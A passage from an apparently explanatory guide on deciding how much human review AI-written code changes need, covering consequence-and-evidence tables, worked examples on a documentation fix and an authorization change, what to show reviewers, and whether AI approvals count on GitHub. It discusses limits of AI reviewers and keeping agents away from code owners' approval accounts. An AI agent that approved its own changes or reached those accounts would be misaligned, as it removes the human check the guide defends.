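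2. **How strong is the evidence?** It is strong if every check ran on the exact version, the validator covered the whole change, and tests that the coding agent didn't write exercise the new behavior. It is weaker if the change is large, mixes several purposes or depends on distant parts of the code, because Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in these cases. Their scores also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, so a team shouldn't assume that results on public code apply to its own.
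3. **Do the reviewers disagree?** Disagreement includes different verdicts from two reviewers or two runs, a finding that nobody has resolved, and a coding agent that disputes a finding.

The answers determine how much a person reads:

| Consequence of failure | Strong evidence, no disagreement | Weak evidence or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low: easy to notice and undo | Merge without a reader, and include the change in random audits | A person reads the disputed or untested part |
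| Medium: disrupts users, but the team can recover | A person reads the purpose, the tests and the main code paths | A person reads the whole change |
| High: exposes or destroys data, loses money or is hard to undo | Someone who knows the system reads the whole change | The author supplies the missing evidence first, then two people read the whole change |

Agreement never moves a change up the table, because reviewers can agree for the same wrong reason.

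Suppose a coding agent corrects a sentence in the user guide about which folders the /safedir function can open. Ordinary code confirms that the change touches only the guide, so the change is low-consequence. The guide builds without errors, the links work, and the validator approves the new sentence after comparing it with the function, so the change merges without human review. But if a second reviewer objects that the sentence describes protection against symbolic links that the function doesn't provide, a person reads the sentence and decides.

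File type alone isn't enough to classify an edit as documentation. A text file with instructions for coding agents belongs on the high-consequence list, even if it looks like part of the guide, because a new sentence in it can change how agents write code across the repository.

Suppose an agent changes an authorization rule so that anyone in the support group can open a document, not only its owner. The edit is one line long, all the tests pass, and two AI reviewers approve it. A person who knows the access rules still reads the whole change, because a mistake could expose customers' documents.

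The human reviewer reads the request and the code before opening the AI reviewers' findings. The reviewer also checks who belongs to the support group, because if it includes outside contractors, the code may do exactly what the request asked and still be unacceptable. The tests should show that people outside the group can't open the document, and that search and export follow the same rule. If the only new test checks that a support employee can open a document, the evidence is weak, and the change goes back for the missing tests before two people read it.

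If one AI reviewer rejects a change and supplies a failing test, the coding agent should deal with the failure before a person is asked to review the objection, since a test can answer the question. But if the reviewer objects that support staff shouldn't have the access the change gives them, the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the access policy, because it can't be settled by testing.

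### What to show the reviewer

The reviewer needs to know what the change is for, why it was sent to a person and what the automated checks left unresolved. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 36% of respondents had used or seen reviewers being given more context on the author's intent, but it was one of the two practices respondents most often chose as helpful. The other was having authors review their own changes, with or without AI, before submitting them.

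For the authorization change, a useful first screen might contain:

- the original request, and a short explanation of the rule before and after the change
- the reason for human review, in this case that the edit affects access to customers' documents
- the changed code, with links to the places that rely on it
- the tests that ran, who or what wrote them, and any behaviour they don't cover
- any files the validator skipped and any checks that failed to finish

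The findings and all the verdicts, including those from earlier runs, should be one click away. On a high-consequence change, the reviewer should note any concerns before reading the findings or verdicts. On a minor change, showing them immediately is reasonable, because the harm from a missed defect would not justify the extra reading.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a summary that lists every finding by severity, with its file and line, next to the results of the automated checks. The list is convenient for an author fixing the problems, but it is a riskier starting point for a human reviewer because it doesn't distinguish code the validator examined and found sound from code it never considered.

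More than half of the respondents to one of Newman and colleagues' questions said AI comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time. One developer has his tool present findings one at a time because he can't tolerate reading fifteen at once and deciding on them all together.

### Whether an AI approval can count

A GitHub repository can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's documentation in 2025, Copilot's reviewer left comments but never formal approvals, so its reviews didn't count towards that number. GitHub has changed the reviewer considerably since then, so a team should test this before relying on it. The team can require one approval in a trial repository, request a review only from Copilot, and see whether GitHub allows the merge. Anthropic said at launch that its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests and that a person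 would still make that decision.

Neither company's policy prevents a team from automating approvals in some other way. The company that He and colleagues studied began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval towards the end of the study. For high-consequence files, a team can use GitHub's code-owner rules to require approval from particular people, and make sure no agent can access those people's accounts.
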